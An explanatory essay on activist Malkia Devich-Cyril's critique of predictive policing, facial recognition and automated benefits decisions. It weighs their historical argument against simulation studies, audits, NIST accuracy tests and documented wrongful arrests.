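# Malkia Devich-Cyril on algorithmic harm and the governance of AI

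## Devich-Cyril, their writings and the systems they criticise

Malkia Devich-Cyril is a US activist and writer on race, media and technology who founded the Center for Media Justice, a national racial justice organisation now called MediaJustice. Police departments, courts and public agencies use software to forecast crime, score defendants and recognise faces. Since at least 2015, Devich-Cyril has argued that this software continues much older forms of racial control and should therefore be treated as a civil rights matter. They start from the institution that buys the software and how it earlier used paper files, informants and telephone taps, whereas much writing on AI ethics starts by asking whether the software is accurate or fair.

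### Life and work

In *What role does media play in writing on race?*, Susan Smith Richardson of the Center for Public Integrity, a US news organisation, links Devich-Cyril's interest in media and social change to a childhood among members of the Black Panther Party. Richardson notes that Devich-Cyril uses the pronoun "they". Devich-Cyril's mother, Janet Cyril, helped found the party's New York chapter and ran its free breakfast programme for children. The FBI watched her under COINTELPRO, the covert programme it began in 1956 to monitor and disrupt political groups.

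Devich-Cyril describes in *Watching the Black Body* (2018) how the FBI's file on Janet Cyril affected the family. In the late 1970s Janet Cyril was an assistant director of mental health programmes in New York's jails, and the FBI sent her file to both the health service that employed her and the corrections officers. The health service rebuffed the FBI, but the corrections department banned her from the jails, so she had to supervise her programmes from outside. FBI agents visited her again two weeks before she died in 2005. The harm to her work came from one office passing a file to another, which required no computer, and this seems to explain why Devich-Cyril's later writing pays so much attention to the routine exchange of records between agencies.

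According to the Columbia School of Professional Studies biography, Devich-Cyril helped coin the term "media justice" in 2002. They co-founded the Center for Media Justice and the Media Action Grassroots Network, an alliance that had about 200 member organisations by late 2015. Much of this work concerned access to technology, including campaigns for cheaper internet service for poor households and for net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. In 2015 they won a Hugh Hefner First Amendment Award for presenting net neutrality as a civil rights issue. Devich-Cyril does not oppose digital technology as such, though a reader who knows only their essays on policing could think so. In *The Antidote to Authoritarianism* (2017) they call the open internet "democracy's antidote to authoritarianism".

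Devich-Cyril joined the Black Lives Matter Global Network after a jury acquitted George Zimmerman, in 2013, of murdering the Black teenager Trayvon Martin, and was among its early members in the San Francisco Bay Area. They still directed the Center for Media Justice in 2018, and by 2020 they were a senior fellow there. Accounts differ on how long they ran the organisation. On a podcast, The Fascism Barometer's *Grief Is the Healing*, they speak of running it for twenty years, with their mother's death at the beginning and the death of their wife, the comedian Alana Devich-Cyril, at the end. The deaths were in 2005 and 2018, which fits the Columbia biography's "more than 10 years" better.

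### The texts

Six texts carry the argument. Devich-Cyril signed the first four as Malkia Cyril, sometimes with a middle name or initial.

- March 2015: *Black America's State of Surveillance*, an essay on police technology and racial hierarchy.
- 13 October 2015: Cyril's keynote at the Computers, Freedom and Privacy conference, which calls for a new civil rights act for the era of big data.
- 8 May 2017: *The Antidote to Authoritarianism*, in The Atlantic, on surveillance and the open internet.
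- 2018: *Watching the Black Body*, in the McSweeney's collection *The End of Trust*, on the FBI's category of "Black Identity Extremist".
- 2020: *Defund Facial Recognition*, in The Atlantic, on ending police use of the technology.
- January 2021: Devich-Cyril's essay in WIRED on deplatforming, the removal of people or groups from online services.

Devich-Cyril does not test software or collect data in these texts. Their figures come from civil liberties groups, university centres and journalists, and some are given without a named source, so anyone who wants to rely on a figure has to trace it. Some details are also wrong. In the March 2015 essay, for instance, they list E-Verify among the databases that store police reports of suspicious behaviour, but US employers use E-Verify to check whether a new hire may legally work. The texts are much better evidence of how people under surveillance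 have experienced it, and of what one part of the racial justice movement wants done.

Devich-Cyril mostly writes about surveillance, data and algorithms, using "algorithm" for any automated procedure that turns records into a forecast or a decision. They mention artificial intelligence by name only in the 2020 essay, once as a technique behind facial recognition and once in connection with IBM, which had an AI ethics board and kept selling AI tools for predictive policing. Reading the six texts as a theory of AI in general would stretch them.

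Since their wife's death, Devich-Cyril has turned largely to grief and its place in political movements. They have been writing a book titled *Radical Loss*, according to the Rosenberg Foundation's *Wielding Grief to Enact Change*, and founded a project of the same name. They still discuss technology occasionally. In an interview from before 2025, Convergence's *Shifting the Narrative*, they describe social media platforms as data mining companies and list artificial intelligence "that's replacing journalists" among the pressures on the news. Beyond that remark, the sources consulted contain no statement by Devich-Cyril from 2022 to 2026 on generative AI (software that produces text or images), data centres or catastrophic risk from AI, though they may well have expressed views on those subjects elsewhere.

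It would also be wrong to fill the gap with MediaJustice's positions. While Devich-Cyril directed the organisation, its campaigns were closely aligned with their essays, but by January 2021 Steven Renderos was its executive director. Devich-Cyril also distinguishes their own position from the organisation's in the 2020 essay. They name MediaJustice as one of several groups that want a complete ban on police facial recognition, then argue for abolition as their own vision.

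### The 2021 essay on deplatforming

Unlike the others, the WIRED essay deals with online speech. After a crowd attacked the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, Facebook, Twitter and YouTube suspended Donald Trump's accounts, and Amazon stopped hosting Parler, a social network that Devich-Cyril calls a neo-Nazi haven. Critics on the left and right objected that companies with the power to silence a president could silence minorities next.

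Devich-Cyril replies that Black users already had less freedom to speak. From 2014 to 2017 they helped run several Black Lives Matter pages on Facebook, and spent hours each day deleting racist abuse and death threats against activists. Users could report a post, but if Facebook's moderation system, human or automated, rejected the report, the post stayed up. Devich-Cyril concludes that a policy that treats all speech alike favours people who can already speak without fear. They argue that platforms should stop claiming to be neutral about race and write rules that support racial equity.

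They back this with a figure from the research firm Zignal Labs, which found that online disinformation fell by 73 per cent in the week after Twitter suspended Trump. The figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because several companies acted within days of one another, so it cannot isolate the effect of Twitter's decision, and a single week is little evidence that the drop lasted. Three years of cleaning up Facebook pages is more persuasive evidence, but it also supports the critics' worry about private power, since a company that left death threats in place for so long cannot be relied on to protect Black speech.

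Devich-Cyril shares some of that worry, and so also looks to legislation. They want laws that hold large technology companies to account for algorithmic discrimination, misuse of data and breaches of competition law. They also want companies to disclose how their algorithms work, because outsiders otherwise cannot tell whether a platform complies with civil rights law. They are more cautious than many critics of the industry about Section 230, the US statute that shields platforms from liability for most of what their users post. They think Congress should reform it narrowly and must never repeal it.

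In their 2020 essay, Devich-Cyril wrote that facial recognition does not need to be improved and "must go". In 2021, however, they approvingly cited a proposal that companies overhaul their algorithms to reward people who fight hate, so they do not reject every attempt to repair an algorithm. Perhaps the difference is that Black activists want to be on Facebook but do not want to be in a police database.

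### How the systems work

The systems that matter for the rest of the argument are predictive policing, pretrial risk assessment, facial recognition, and the software that helps decide who receives public benefits and services.

Predictive policing software uses past records to forecast where crime will happen or who will be involved. For forecasts about places, it usually uses a police department's list of past incidents, with the type of offence, location and time of each. The program finds spots where incidents cluster or recur, ranks small areas of the city by expected risk, and produces a map for the next shift. Commanders send patrols to the marked areas. For forecasts about people, the program uses data such as arrests, police stops and known associates to produce a list of names for officers to watch. The Los Angeles police tried both approaches, with a product named PredPol for places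 and a programme named Laser that also picked out individuals.

Devich-Cyril uses "predictive policing" more loosely. In the March 2015 essay they treat it as another name for "Total Information Awareness", a Pentagon data-mining project of the early 2000s, and they give "Broken Windows" as New York City's version of it. Broken windows policing means cracking down on minor offences, such as selling loose cigarettes, in the belief that disorder invites serious crime, and it requires no forecasts or computers. Devich-Cyril blurs the two partly on purpose, because they think the software extends the older strategy. In the October keynote they call it the "big brother" of broken windows policing. Findings about PredPol therefore don't necessarily apply to everything they call predictive policing.

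Judges use a pretrial risk assessment after an arrest to help decide whether the defendant goes home, pays bail or waits in jail for the trial. The tool's developers use past defendants' files to find which facts were associated with a missed court date or a new arrest. These typically include age, the current charge, earlier convictions and earlier failures to appear. The developers assign points to each fact. Court staff enter the new defendant's details, and the program adds up the points and gives the judge a score, often with a label such as "low" or "high" risk.

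Suppose police rearrested 30 of every 100 past defendants who had a certain score. A judge can learn from the score that a new defendant resembles this group, but not whether police would rearrest that defendant. If the judge treats the score as a warning and jails everyone who has it, 70 of every 100 are false positives, people the system wrongly flagged. No threshold removes the problem, because a stricter one wrongly flags fewer people but misses more of those whom police would have rearrested.

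In the October 2015 keynote, Devich-Cyril complains of algorithms that "mete out sentences", though strictly speaking judges do that. Joanna Redden, a researcher at the Data Justice Lab, writes more precisely in *Data justice* (2025) that the scores from such algorithms inform decisions about bail and sentencing. How much this distinction matters depends on how often judges depart from the scores.

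Facial recognition software finds the face in a picture, converts it into a long list of numbers that describes it, and measures how close that list is to the lists for stored pictures. If two lists are closer than a set threshold, the software reports a match. A phone makes one such comparison to verify that the person unlocking it is its owner. Police more often want to identify a stranger, so they compare a still from a video with an entire database of mugshots, driving licence photos or pictures from the web, and get back a list of likely candidates. An analyst or detective then chooses among them, and officers may question or arrest the person chosen.

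The second task gets far harder as the database grows. Suppose software confuses two strangers only once in a million comparisons. On a phone, that error rate hardly matters. Devich-Cyril put the FBI's searchable collection in 2020 at 641 million images, and a single search of it at that rate would produce about 640 false matches. They put the private company Clearview AI's database at about 3 billion photographs. Police can raise the match threshold or look only at the top few candidates, but then they risk missing the right person, who may not be in the database at all.

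The 2020 essay also ties facial recognition to eugenics and to the pseudoscience that claimed to read character from the shape of the head. This is misleading as a description of the software, because a program that matches two photographs does not assess character. The comparison better fits the "fear detection" that Devich-Cyril mentions Amazon adding to its Rekognition software, because that feature infers something about a person's inner state from their face.

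Automated decisions about benefits and public services vary more. The input may be an application form, wage and tax records, a medical assessment or data from other agencies. Some programs apply fixed rules to decide whether a person is eligible, how much money they get or how many hours of home care they receive. Others produce a score that marks a claim as possible fraud or a family as a possible case of child neglect. A caseworker may review the result before anything happens, or the system may send a refusal letter without anyone checking it.

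Redden reports that investigations of policing and child welfare systems found heavy weight on facts such as a person's postal code or whether they receive benefits. Although neither fact records race, both can stand in for ethnicity or poverty, so a family may look riskier because it has asked the state for help. People in several countries have won court cases over automated systems, in some cases because the system denied them an individual decision or due process.

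Devich-Cyril discusses this last kind of system only briefly. In the March 2015 essay, they list public benefits programmes, along with AT&T, Walmart and the local beat officer, among those who spy on Black communities. In the October keynote, they object to the automation of public decisions "without any public input".

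## The argument from history and from biased police records

Devich-Cyril's case against predictive policing has four steps, which they spread over the two 2015 texts and *Watching the Black Body*:

1. American governments have long watched Black people in order to control them.
2. Police records are partly a product of that watching.
3. Software that learns from the records sends officers back to the same people and places.
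4. The instructions now come from a computer, so they look neutral and people find them harder to challenge.

Devich-Cyril writes mostly about the history and very little about the software. Researchers have focused on the software, so there is now a fair amount of evidence on whether it behaves as Devich-Cyril expects.

### Passes, lanterns and FBI files

In the October 2015 keynote, Cyril starts with the 1700s, when a Black person needed a pass to walk the streets safely. A white person had to vouch for the holder, and every white person had the authority to enforce the system. In *Watching the Black Body*, Cyril adds the lantern laws of eighteenth-century New York, which required enslaved Black people to carry a light if they went out at night without a white person. The scholar Simone Browne describes these laws in *Dark Matters*.

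In the twentieth century the telephone company helped the FBI wiretap civil rights leaders. Files stolen from an FBI office in 1971 showed that the bureau did not need signs of dissent before it watched a Black person. The Senate set up the Church Committee in 1975 to investigate, and the committee's final report criticised the FBI for using vague ideas such as "preventive intelligence" to justify watching citizens who had committed no crime. This is probably the closest link between COINTELPRO and predictive policing, since both involve gathering information in the name of crimes that have not happened.

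This history includes the FBI file that led to Janet Cyril losing her access to New York's jails. It also includes the agents' last visit, when they demanded that she testify in a secret proceeding against other former Panthers or face arrest. She could barely walk, and she refused. Devich-Cyril then turns to December 2017, when FBI agents in Dallas arrested Rakem Balogun on a firearms charge. Balogun spent five months in prison before prosecutors dropped the case, and he learned that the FBI had been monitoring him for years. Devich-Cyril attributes the arrest to a Facebook post that criticised the police.

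Much of this comes from the FBI's own files and a Senate inquiry, so it is strong evidence of past abuse and the motives behind it. The family's testimony shows who suffered, in a way that a statistical audit cannot. A police force with such a record should have to prove that a new tool is safe before anyone trusts it.

But the history does not show that every new system must do the same. FBI agents targeted the Panthers because of their politics, whereas a program that ranks squares on a map may or may not produce a racial disparity, and can produce one without anyone intending it. Devich-Cyril sometimes writes as if intent were settled, as when they call mass incarceration "a system working perfectly as intended". Some of their figures are also weaker evidence than they seem. They report that about 75 per cent of the suspicious activity reports in one Los Angeles review concerned people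 of colour, but people of colour make up roughly 70 per cent of the city's population.

### Power instead of privacy

Devich-Cyril told the 2015 conference that for Black communities the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches and seizures, has never been about privacy as such: "It's about sovereignty. It's about power." Devich-Cyril objects to governments and companies reaching into the lives of people who have no say in it, to control or profit from them. Many other opponents of surveillance treat it as a privacy problem.

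In one of the keynote's examples, armed agents in New Orleans handcuffed Jimmy Barraza, a Honduran migrant worker, while he was unloading groceries in August 2013. A mobile fingerprint check turned up an old deportation order. The scanner apparently worked, but Devich-Cyril still objects because they think the agents stopped Barraza for being Latino. A more accurate scanner or a more secure database would not answer that objection.

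Devich-Cyril also rejects the usual contrast between mass surveillance, which covers everyone, and targeted surveillance, which supposedly spares the innocent. They define mass surveillance as watching all or part of a society outside a specific investigation and without transparency or legal limits, so spying on the Muslims of New York counts. This is a good reply to people who regard targeting as a safeguard, since a man the police watch because of his mosque gains nothing when they ignore the church next door. Still, Devich-Cyril goes too far in saying that there is "no true distinction", because a court-approved wiretap on one suspect falls outside their own definition.

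In the keynote, Devich-Cyril says that using algorithms to hand out sentences, set city budgets and automate public decisions "sounds like Black codes", the laws with which Southern states restricted the work and movement of freed slaves after the Civil War. They also compare it to Jim Crow, the segregation laws that followed. The comparison is strongest on the lack of public input, because most Black Southerners had no vote on those laws either. It is weaker on intent, since legislators wrote the Black codes to keep freed people subordinate, while a city that automates its budget may only want to save money. Devich-Cyril bases their demand for a new civil rights act on the algorithms' effects, which they consider just as discriminatory and harder to see.

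### How records can mislead

In the March 2015 essay, which Common Dreams carried, Devich-Cyril calls predictive policing deceptive because "it presumes data inputs to be neutral. They aren't." Devich-Cyril does not explain in detail how the data are biased, but Ruha Benjamin, a scholar of African American studies at Princeton, does in Truthout's *Black Communities Are Already Living in a Tech Dystopia*. Benjamin grew up in South Central Los Angeles, where police frisked pupils at the school gates, and later studied in Westwood, where offences happened in private and went undetected. A program trained on the resulting records will send officers to South Central under what Benjamin calls a "veneer of objectivity".

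Devich-Cyril's loose use of "predictive policing" makes their claim harder to test. They attack "indiscriminate data collection", which fairly describes the Pentagon's Total Information Awareness project but not PredPol, which uses only the type, place and time of past crimes. Broken windows policing is a source of bad data for a program like PredPol, because officers who go looking for minor offences create records wherever they look. In the keynote Devich-Cyril is more careful and treats total information awareness as a goal of the police, not as another name for predictive policing.

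An example shows when the records are misleading. Suppose two districts, A and B, each have 200 crimes a month. Police patrolled A more heavily in the past, so the database holds 600 crimes from A and 400 from B. The city has ten patrols, and each records ten crimes a month wherever it goes.

If the software assigns patrols in proportion to the records, six go to A and four to B. They record 60 crimes in A and 40 in B, so A still has 60 per cent of the records every month, and the police never learn that the districts are alike. If commanders instead send eight of the ten patrols to whichever district has more records, the ten patrols add 80 crimes a month to A's total and 20 to B's, and the false gap grows.

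Victims' reports of crime weaken the loop, because people call the police whether or not a patrol is nearby. The table adds 50 such reports a month from each district.

| Patrols | Residents' reports | A's share of records after ten months | A's share in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to records | None | 60% | 60% |
| Eight of ten to the "hotter" district | None | 70% | 80% |
| In proportion to records | 50 a month per district | 56% | 50% |
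| Eight of ten to the "hotter" district | 50 a month per district | 63% | 65% |

With proportional patrols, the reports slowly correct the error. With concentrated patrols they only limit it.

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, worked through a similar problem with chance included. In their model, an urn holds a red ball for every past record in one district and a black ball for every record in the other. Each day an officer draws a ball, puts it back, patrols the matching district, and adds a ball of that colour after finding a crime. If the two districts have equal crime rates and the urn starts with r red and b black balls, the long-run share of red is a random draw from a Beta(r, b) distribution, whose average is r/(r + b), and the true crime rates have no influence on it. An urn that starts with 600 red and 400 black balls will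 end up close to 60 per cent red, while one that starts with 6 and 4 could easily end up anywhere between 30 and 86 per cent red.

The model also exaggerates small real differences in crime. If officers find a crime on 10 per cent of visits to one district and 11 per cent of visits to the other, the model eventually sends them only to the 11 per cent district. Ensign and colleagues propose correcting this by discarding more of the crimes that officers discover in places they visit often. If officers spend 90 per cent of their time in a district, the department drops 90 per cent of the crimes they discover there from the model's data. In simulations, this brought patrols roughly back in line with true crime rates. However, the proof assumes that officers discover crimes, and residents report them, at rates that match real crime. Devich-Cyril's complaint is largely that police records do not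 match real crime.

The loop's effect therefore depends on the type of crime. According to *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024), victims and witnesses supply about 80 per cent of crime reports and police on the scene about 6 per cent. Burglary victims usually call the police, but drug possession usually has no victim to report it, so records of it mostly reflect where officers search.

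Crime data from victims' reports can be biased too. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, simulated crime in Bogotá using survey data on how often residents of each district report it. The predicted hot spots shifted from districts with high crime and low reporting to districts where people reported more. Some places would get too many police and others too few, even if every officer behaved impartially.

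### The loop in simulation

Kristian Lum and William Isaac tested the argument on real police records in *To predict and serve?* (2016). They estimated drug use in Oakland, California, by combining a national health survey with a synthetic population, an artificial set of residents with the same make-up as the real one. Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city, but police made about 200 times as many drug arrests in the areas around West Oakland and International Boulevard, where most residents were poor and not white, as elsewhere.

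Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the drug records for each day of 2011. The algorithm would have targeted Black residents for patrols at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was about the same in both groups. Next they assumed that officers would find 20 per cent more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and fed those extra crimes back into the data. The algorithm then predicted a steadily higher concentration of crime in the places it had already flagged.

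No officer followed these predictions, and the 20 per cent is an assumption. PredPol's chief executive, Brian MacDonald, also objected in Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing* that the company does not predict drug crimes, because officers can enforce drug laws selectively. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group defends the simulation in its *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016) by arguing that the loop would appear even if the drug-use estimates were wrong, as long as officers found additional crime where the program sent them. That is a fair defence of the loop, but the racial disparity in the results still comes from drug arrests, and a program that used only burglaries might produce a smaller disparity.

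In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) compared PredPol with hot spot policing, the older practice of sending patrols wherever recent crimes cluster. They simulated 300 days in Baltimore under eight combinations of police numbers, crime types and reporting. Both approaches produced feedback loops. PredPol was usually more accurate, and on average it divided police more evenly between Black and white neighbourhoods, though the researchers warn that it might become more biased than hot spot policing over a longer period.

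In some of the settings that used all types of crime, the loop drifted towards white neighbourhoods. This is hard to reconcile with the argument from history, which implies the opposite drift given Baltimore's long record of segregation and aggressive policing. It also means that a city could stop using PredPol, return to ordinary hot spot maps and still have the problem.

### What happened in police departments

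The Markup (2021), a US technology news outlet, worked with Gizmodo to examine the recommendations of a deployed system rather than a simulation. They analysed more than 5.9 million predictions that PredPol had produced for 38 police and sheriff's departments. The reporters found the predictions on an unprotected server. In 32 of the 38 jurisdictions, Black or Latino residents made up a larger share of the most-targeted neighbourhoods than of the whole jurisdiction. In 28, white residents were over-represented in the least-targeted neighbourhoods. Across the jurisdictions, the median correlation between predictions and the Black share of the population was weak, at 0.16. Ten jurisdictions did not follow the general pattern, and in some of those the program had flagged places such as shopping-centre car parks.

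MacDonald replied that the targeted areas received more predictions because people there reported more crime. The audit cannot rule this out, since nobody has a complete count of crime to compare with the predictions. US government figures from 2012 give the reply some support because they show that Black, Latino and poorer victims were more likely to go to the police than white and richer ones. Devich-Cyril's account barely accounts for Black residents who call the police because they want help.

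The audit did not show the feedback loop operating either. In the 11 departments that released arrest data, officers made arrests in the flagged areas at about the same rate whether or not PredPol had predicted a crime that day. Nearly every department refused to disclose whether officers had followed the predictions.

The strongest evidence on the other side is in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018), which uses data from an experiment with real patrols in three Los Angeles police divisions. Each day, officers received a map from either the algorithm or a human analyst, chosen at random, without knowing which. The racial make-up of the people they arrested did not differ significantly between algorithm days and analyst days. PredPol's founders were among the authors, but random assignment makes the result hard to dismiss.

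The result is narrower than the title suggests, though. The algorithm forecast burglary, car theft and theft from cars, which victims usually report. The trial did not cover stops and searches that ended without an arrest. It also compared the algorithm with human analysts, so if the analysts' maps already led to biased arrests, the algorithm could lead to equally biased arrests and still appear harmless. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the arrests were biased. Their trial is good evidence that the software did not make racial disparities in arrests worse, but it does not contradict Devich-Cyril's description of "new technology doing some very old work".

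Some departments hardly used the software they had bought. In Plainfield, New Jersey, officers visited only 129 of 23,760 predicted locations, and officials insisted that even those visits were coincidences. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) reports that fewer than 100 of the 23,631 unpatrolled predictions matched a reported crime, a success rate below half a per cent. The rate was bound to be low, because the police recorded only 336 crimes of the relevant types in the period, and even one correct prediction for each would have given a rate of about 1.4 per cent. The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) gives a better measure, the share of those 336 crimes that the software anticipated, which was still poor at 34, or 10 per cent. But officers who ignore a forecast cannot start a feedback loop, and the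 main cost to Plainfield was probably the subscription, at $20,500 for the first year.

PredPol renamed itself Geolitica in 2021, and in 2023 WIRED reported that the company would close at the end of that year. SoundThinking, formerly called ShotSpotter, hired Geolitica's engineers and took over its customers, but said it had not bought the crime-prediction code.

Lists of people seem to have done more direct harm than maps. Chicago's police gave risk scores to individuals on a "heat list" that eventually held more than 400,000 names. The law professor Andrew Guthrie Ferguson told Hayes, the host of Truthout's *Movement Memos* podcast, that arrests raised a person's score, so heavy policing of a neighbourhood put more of its young men on the list. Hayes describes one of them, Robert McDaniel, whose police record consisted of marijuana and dice games. Other residents shot McDaniel twice, by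 his account because frequent police visits had convinced them he was an informant. Chicago shut the programme down after protests, and reviewers could not show that it had reduced violence.

### A benefits system that needed no police records

Devich-Cyril's complaint about automated public decisions extends to welfare. One of the clearest failures there was at Michigan's unemployment agency, which began using a program called MiDAS in October 2013 to look for fraud in benefit claims. MiDAS compared claimants' statements with employers' wage records, and often spread a person's earnings evenly over a three-month quarter. Someone who worked for six weeks, lost the job and then honestly claimed benefits could therefore appear to have hidden wages.

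The program sent claimants a questionnaire, often to an online account they no longer checked. If a claimant did not answer, it recorded fraud without requiring staff to review the case. The agency then demanded the money back plus a penalty of four times the amount, and seized wages and tax refunds to collect it. The agency later reviewed 22,427 of these automatic findings and reversed about 93 per cent.

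It stopped making fully automatic findings in 2015. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court allowed claimants to seek damages for violations of their right to due process, and the state agreed to a $20 million settlement the same year.

MiDAS fits the keynote's complaint about power much better than the essay's complaint about data. The agency could take people's wages before hearing their side, and most of them had just lost a job and could not easily fight back. But the false findings came from bad arithmetic and missing staff, not from a biased record of past policing. Cleaner historical data would not have prevented them, but requiring an official to speak to the claimant before the agency took any money might have.

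## Accuracy tests, fairness measures and the case against technical repair

Devich-Cyril has twice rejected the proposal to deal with biased records by correcting the records or the software. In *The Antidote to Authoritarianism*, they criticise people who present mathematics as the cure for bias, when "data derived from discriminatory processes reinforces, not eliminates, bias". In *Defund Facial Recognition*, they go further, writing that facial recognition and other biometric policing "don't need more oversight, or to be reformed or improved".

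Devich-Cyril often makes two objections in the same paragraph, but the evidence for them is quite different. One is that the tools make more mistakes about Black people, which researchers can test and engineers might be able to fix. The other is that even an accurate tool strengthens a harmful institution. An accuracy test could not refute this second objection, because it concerns what the police do with correct answers.

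### The study behind "up to 100 times"

The 2020 essay cites a study in which Black and Asian American people were up to 100 times more likely than white men to be misidentified. Devich-Cyril does not name the study, but the figure matches the results Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) published in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government laboratory. They tested 189 mostly commercial algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs were mugshots, immigration and visa application portraits, and border-crossing pictures.

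Grother and colleagues counted two kinds of error. Rates of false negatives, or failures to link two photographs of the same person, usually differed between groups by a factor of less than three. In US mugshots, these rates were lowest for Black faces. Rates of false positives, or matches between photographs of different people, often differed by a factor of 10 to more than 100. They were highest for people born in West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and lowest for Eastern Europeans. In US mugshots, false positive rates were highest for American Indians and also raised for Black and Asian people.

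Devich-Cyril picked the error that matters for wrongful arrests. But the factor of 100 comes from comparing people born in different countries, using good portraits from immigration files, so it is not a direct comparison of Black and white Americans. The algorithms varied widely. Several Chinese algorithms had low false positive rates on East Asian faces, which suggests that the choice of training pictures matters. A few developers' search algorithms had no detectable gap in false positives. Facial recognition therefore does not have to fail more often on Black faces, though a police department that never checks its own product could easily have one that does.

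The figure is also a poor guide to an ordinary police investigation. Grother and colleagues used no surveillance footage, which is often all the police have. Detectives also commonly set the software to return a fixed number of candidates, say 50, whoever is in the picture. If the culprit is not in the database, all 50 are wrong, whatever the culprit's race. As Grother and colleagues point out, the software's unequal false positive rates then don't matter, and everything depends on the person who reviews the list. People are not very good at comparing strangers' faces.

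### Newer software and the gaps that remain

The best face recognition software has become much more accurate. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* (2026), the error rate in one NIST search test fell by a factor of five between 2020 and 2025. Searching 1.6 million mugshots, the leading algorithm missed a correct match about once in 2,000 searches and returned a false match about once in 300.

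The demographic gaps persist. In *FRTE Demographics*, NIST measures them by comparing good portraits of two different people of the same sex, age group and region of birth. In the March 2025 results, the top algorithm's false positive rate was 358 times as high for West African women over 65 as for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50, or roughly one in 50 comparisons against one in 15,000. On average across the ten best algorithms, the rate for West Africans was about 23 times the rate for Eastern Europeans. In the June slides *Face Recognition*, Grother (2026) still reports demographic differences in false matches for most of the algorithms that developers submit.

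The figure of 358 is somewhat suspect. It compares the small group with the worst result to the one with the best, and dividing one noisy estimate by another makes the result noisier. Wrongly labelled photographs can also look like false matches, and they may be more common in some countries' files. Brendan Klare, the chief scientist of a face recognition company, told the Federation's researchers that the racial gap in practice is about 1.5 to one. His figure is also somewhat suspect, because his company sells the technology. The average of 23 is probably the most useful of the three, although it still comes from good photographs.

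Error rates rise sharply with poor photographs. The algorithm that was most accurate on mugshots missed about one correct match in 500 on those images, but about one in 30 when it compared visa portraits with pictures from a kiosk. Kiosk pictures are still far better than most security footage. Nobody has a large collection of bad photographs with known identities and races, so the racial gap in error rates under the conditions police face is largely unmeasured.

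A calculation in Grother's slides also connects accuracy with Devich-Cyril's argument from history. Suppose a database holds 20,000 people from group A and 80,000 from group B. The software confuses two strangers from A once in 100,000 comparisons and two strangers from B once in 10 million, and never confuses an A with a B. A search for someone who is not in the database produces on average 20,000 ÷ 100,000 = 0.2 false matches if the person is from A, and 80,000 ÷ 10 million = 0.008 if the person is from B. On average, 1,000 such searches for each group produce 200 false matches for A and 8 for B.

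If the police then arrest more members of A, so that the database holds 40,000 of them, the 200 false matches become 400 with no change to the software. Even a program with identical error rates for both groups would produce more false matches for the group with more people in the database. Debiasing the algorithm cannot remove this effect, because it comes from the police's choice of whom to arrest and photograph.

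### Wrongful arrests

The Federation of American Scientists counted at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States as of March 2026, mostly of Black people. By June, CBS News put the number at over a dozen in *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*. More Florida cases came out in the autumn. In *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*, Payne (2026) describes how a 38-year-old Jacksonville man lost $45,000 and a court separated him from his daughter.

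These are only the cases that became public. They leave out defendants who took plea deals or never learned that detectives used the software. New York's police made 2,878 arrests resulting from facial recognition in their first five years of using it. Nobody can calculate an error rate from that figure and the dozen known mistakes, even though a dozen looks small by comparison.

Bad software only partly explains wrongful arrests. Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail after a facial recognition search on a grainy picture of a hooded, half-hidden face, and the police had no corroborating evidence. Officers held Porcha Woodruff for 11 hours over a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, although the suspect on the footage was not pregnant. Richard Dillon told the police he had been more than 300 miles from the scene. According to McConvey's *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police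 show how not to use facial recognition* (2026), Jacksonville officers treated possible matches as probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest, when they should have treated them as leads to investigate.

White people can be victims as well. A Tennessee grandmother spent nearly six months in jail over a bank fraud in North Dakota, a state she had never visited, and lost her home because she could not pay her bills. McConvey (2026), in *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*, reports that her lawsuit makes the same complaint about probable cause.

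More accurate software would have prevented some of these arrests. A rule requiring officers to find independent evidence before making an arrest might have prevented most of them. Such a rule is a form of oversight, which is a problem for the 2020 essay's claim that the technology does not need more oversight. Devich-Cyril could answer that police departments ignore such rules, and the Florida cases partly support that answer. But poor enforcement doesn't show that oversight is useless while the police still have the software.

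### When the match is correct

Better accuracy does not answer the objection about police power, and may strengthen it. According to the 2020 essay, police used facial recognition in 2015 to track and arrest people protesting in Baltimore over the death of Freddie Gray. A more accurate program would have found more of them. Guariglia (2025) takes the same view in *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that considers the technology too dangerous "whether it is fully accurate or not".

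Trying to reduce bias in facial recognition can itself do harm. Devich-Cyril cites reports that Google contractors, collecting face scans to improve the technology's accuracy, misled homeless Black people into being scanned. Greater accuracy can also encourage wider use. If the error rate halves but police run four times as many searches, the number of false matches doubles.

Facial recognition also has benefits, which increase with accuracy. Police in New Delhi used it to identify almost 3,000 missing children, and investigators elsewhere have used it to find victims of sex trafficking. Whether someone sees NIST's results as good news or a warning therefore depends on whether they expect the police to use the tool mostly to solve serious crimes or to use it against protesters. Devich-Cyril's conclusion depends on their view of policing, which accuracy tests cannot confirm or refute.

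### COMPAS and the conflict between fairness measures

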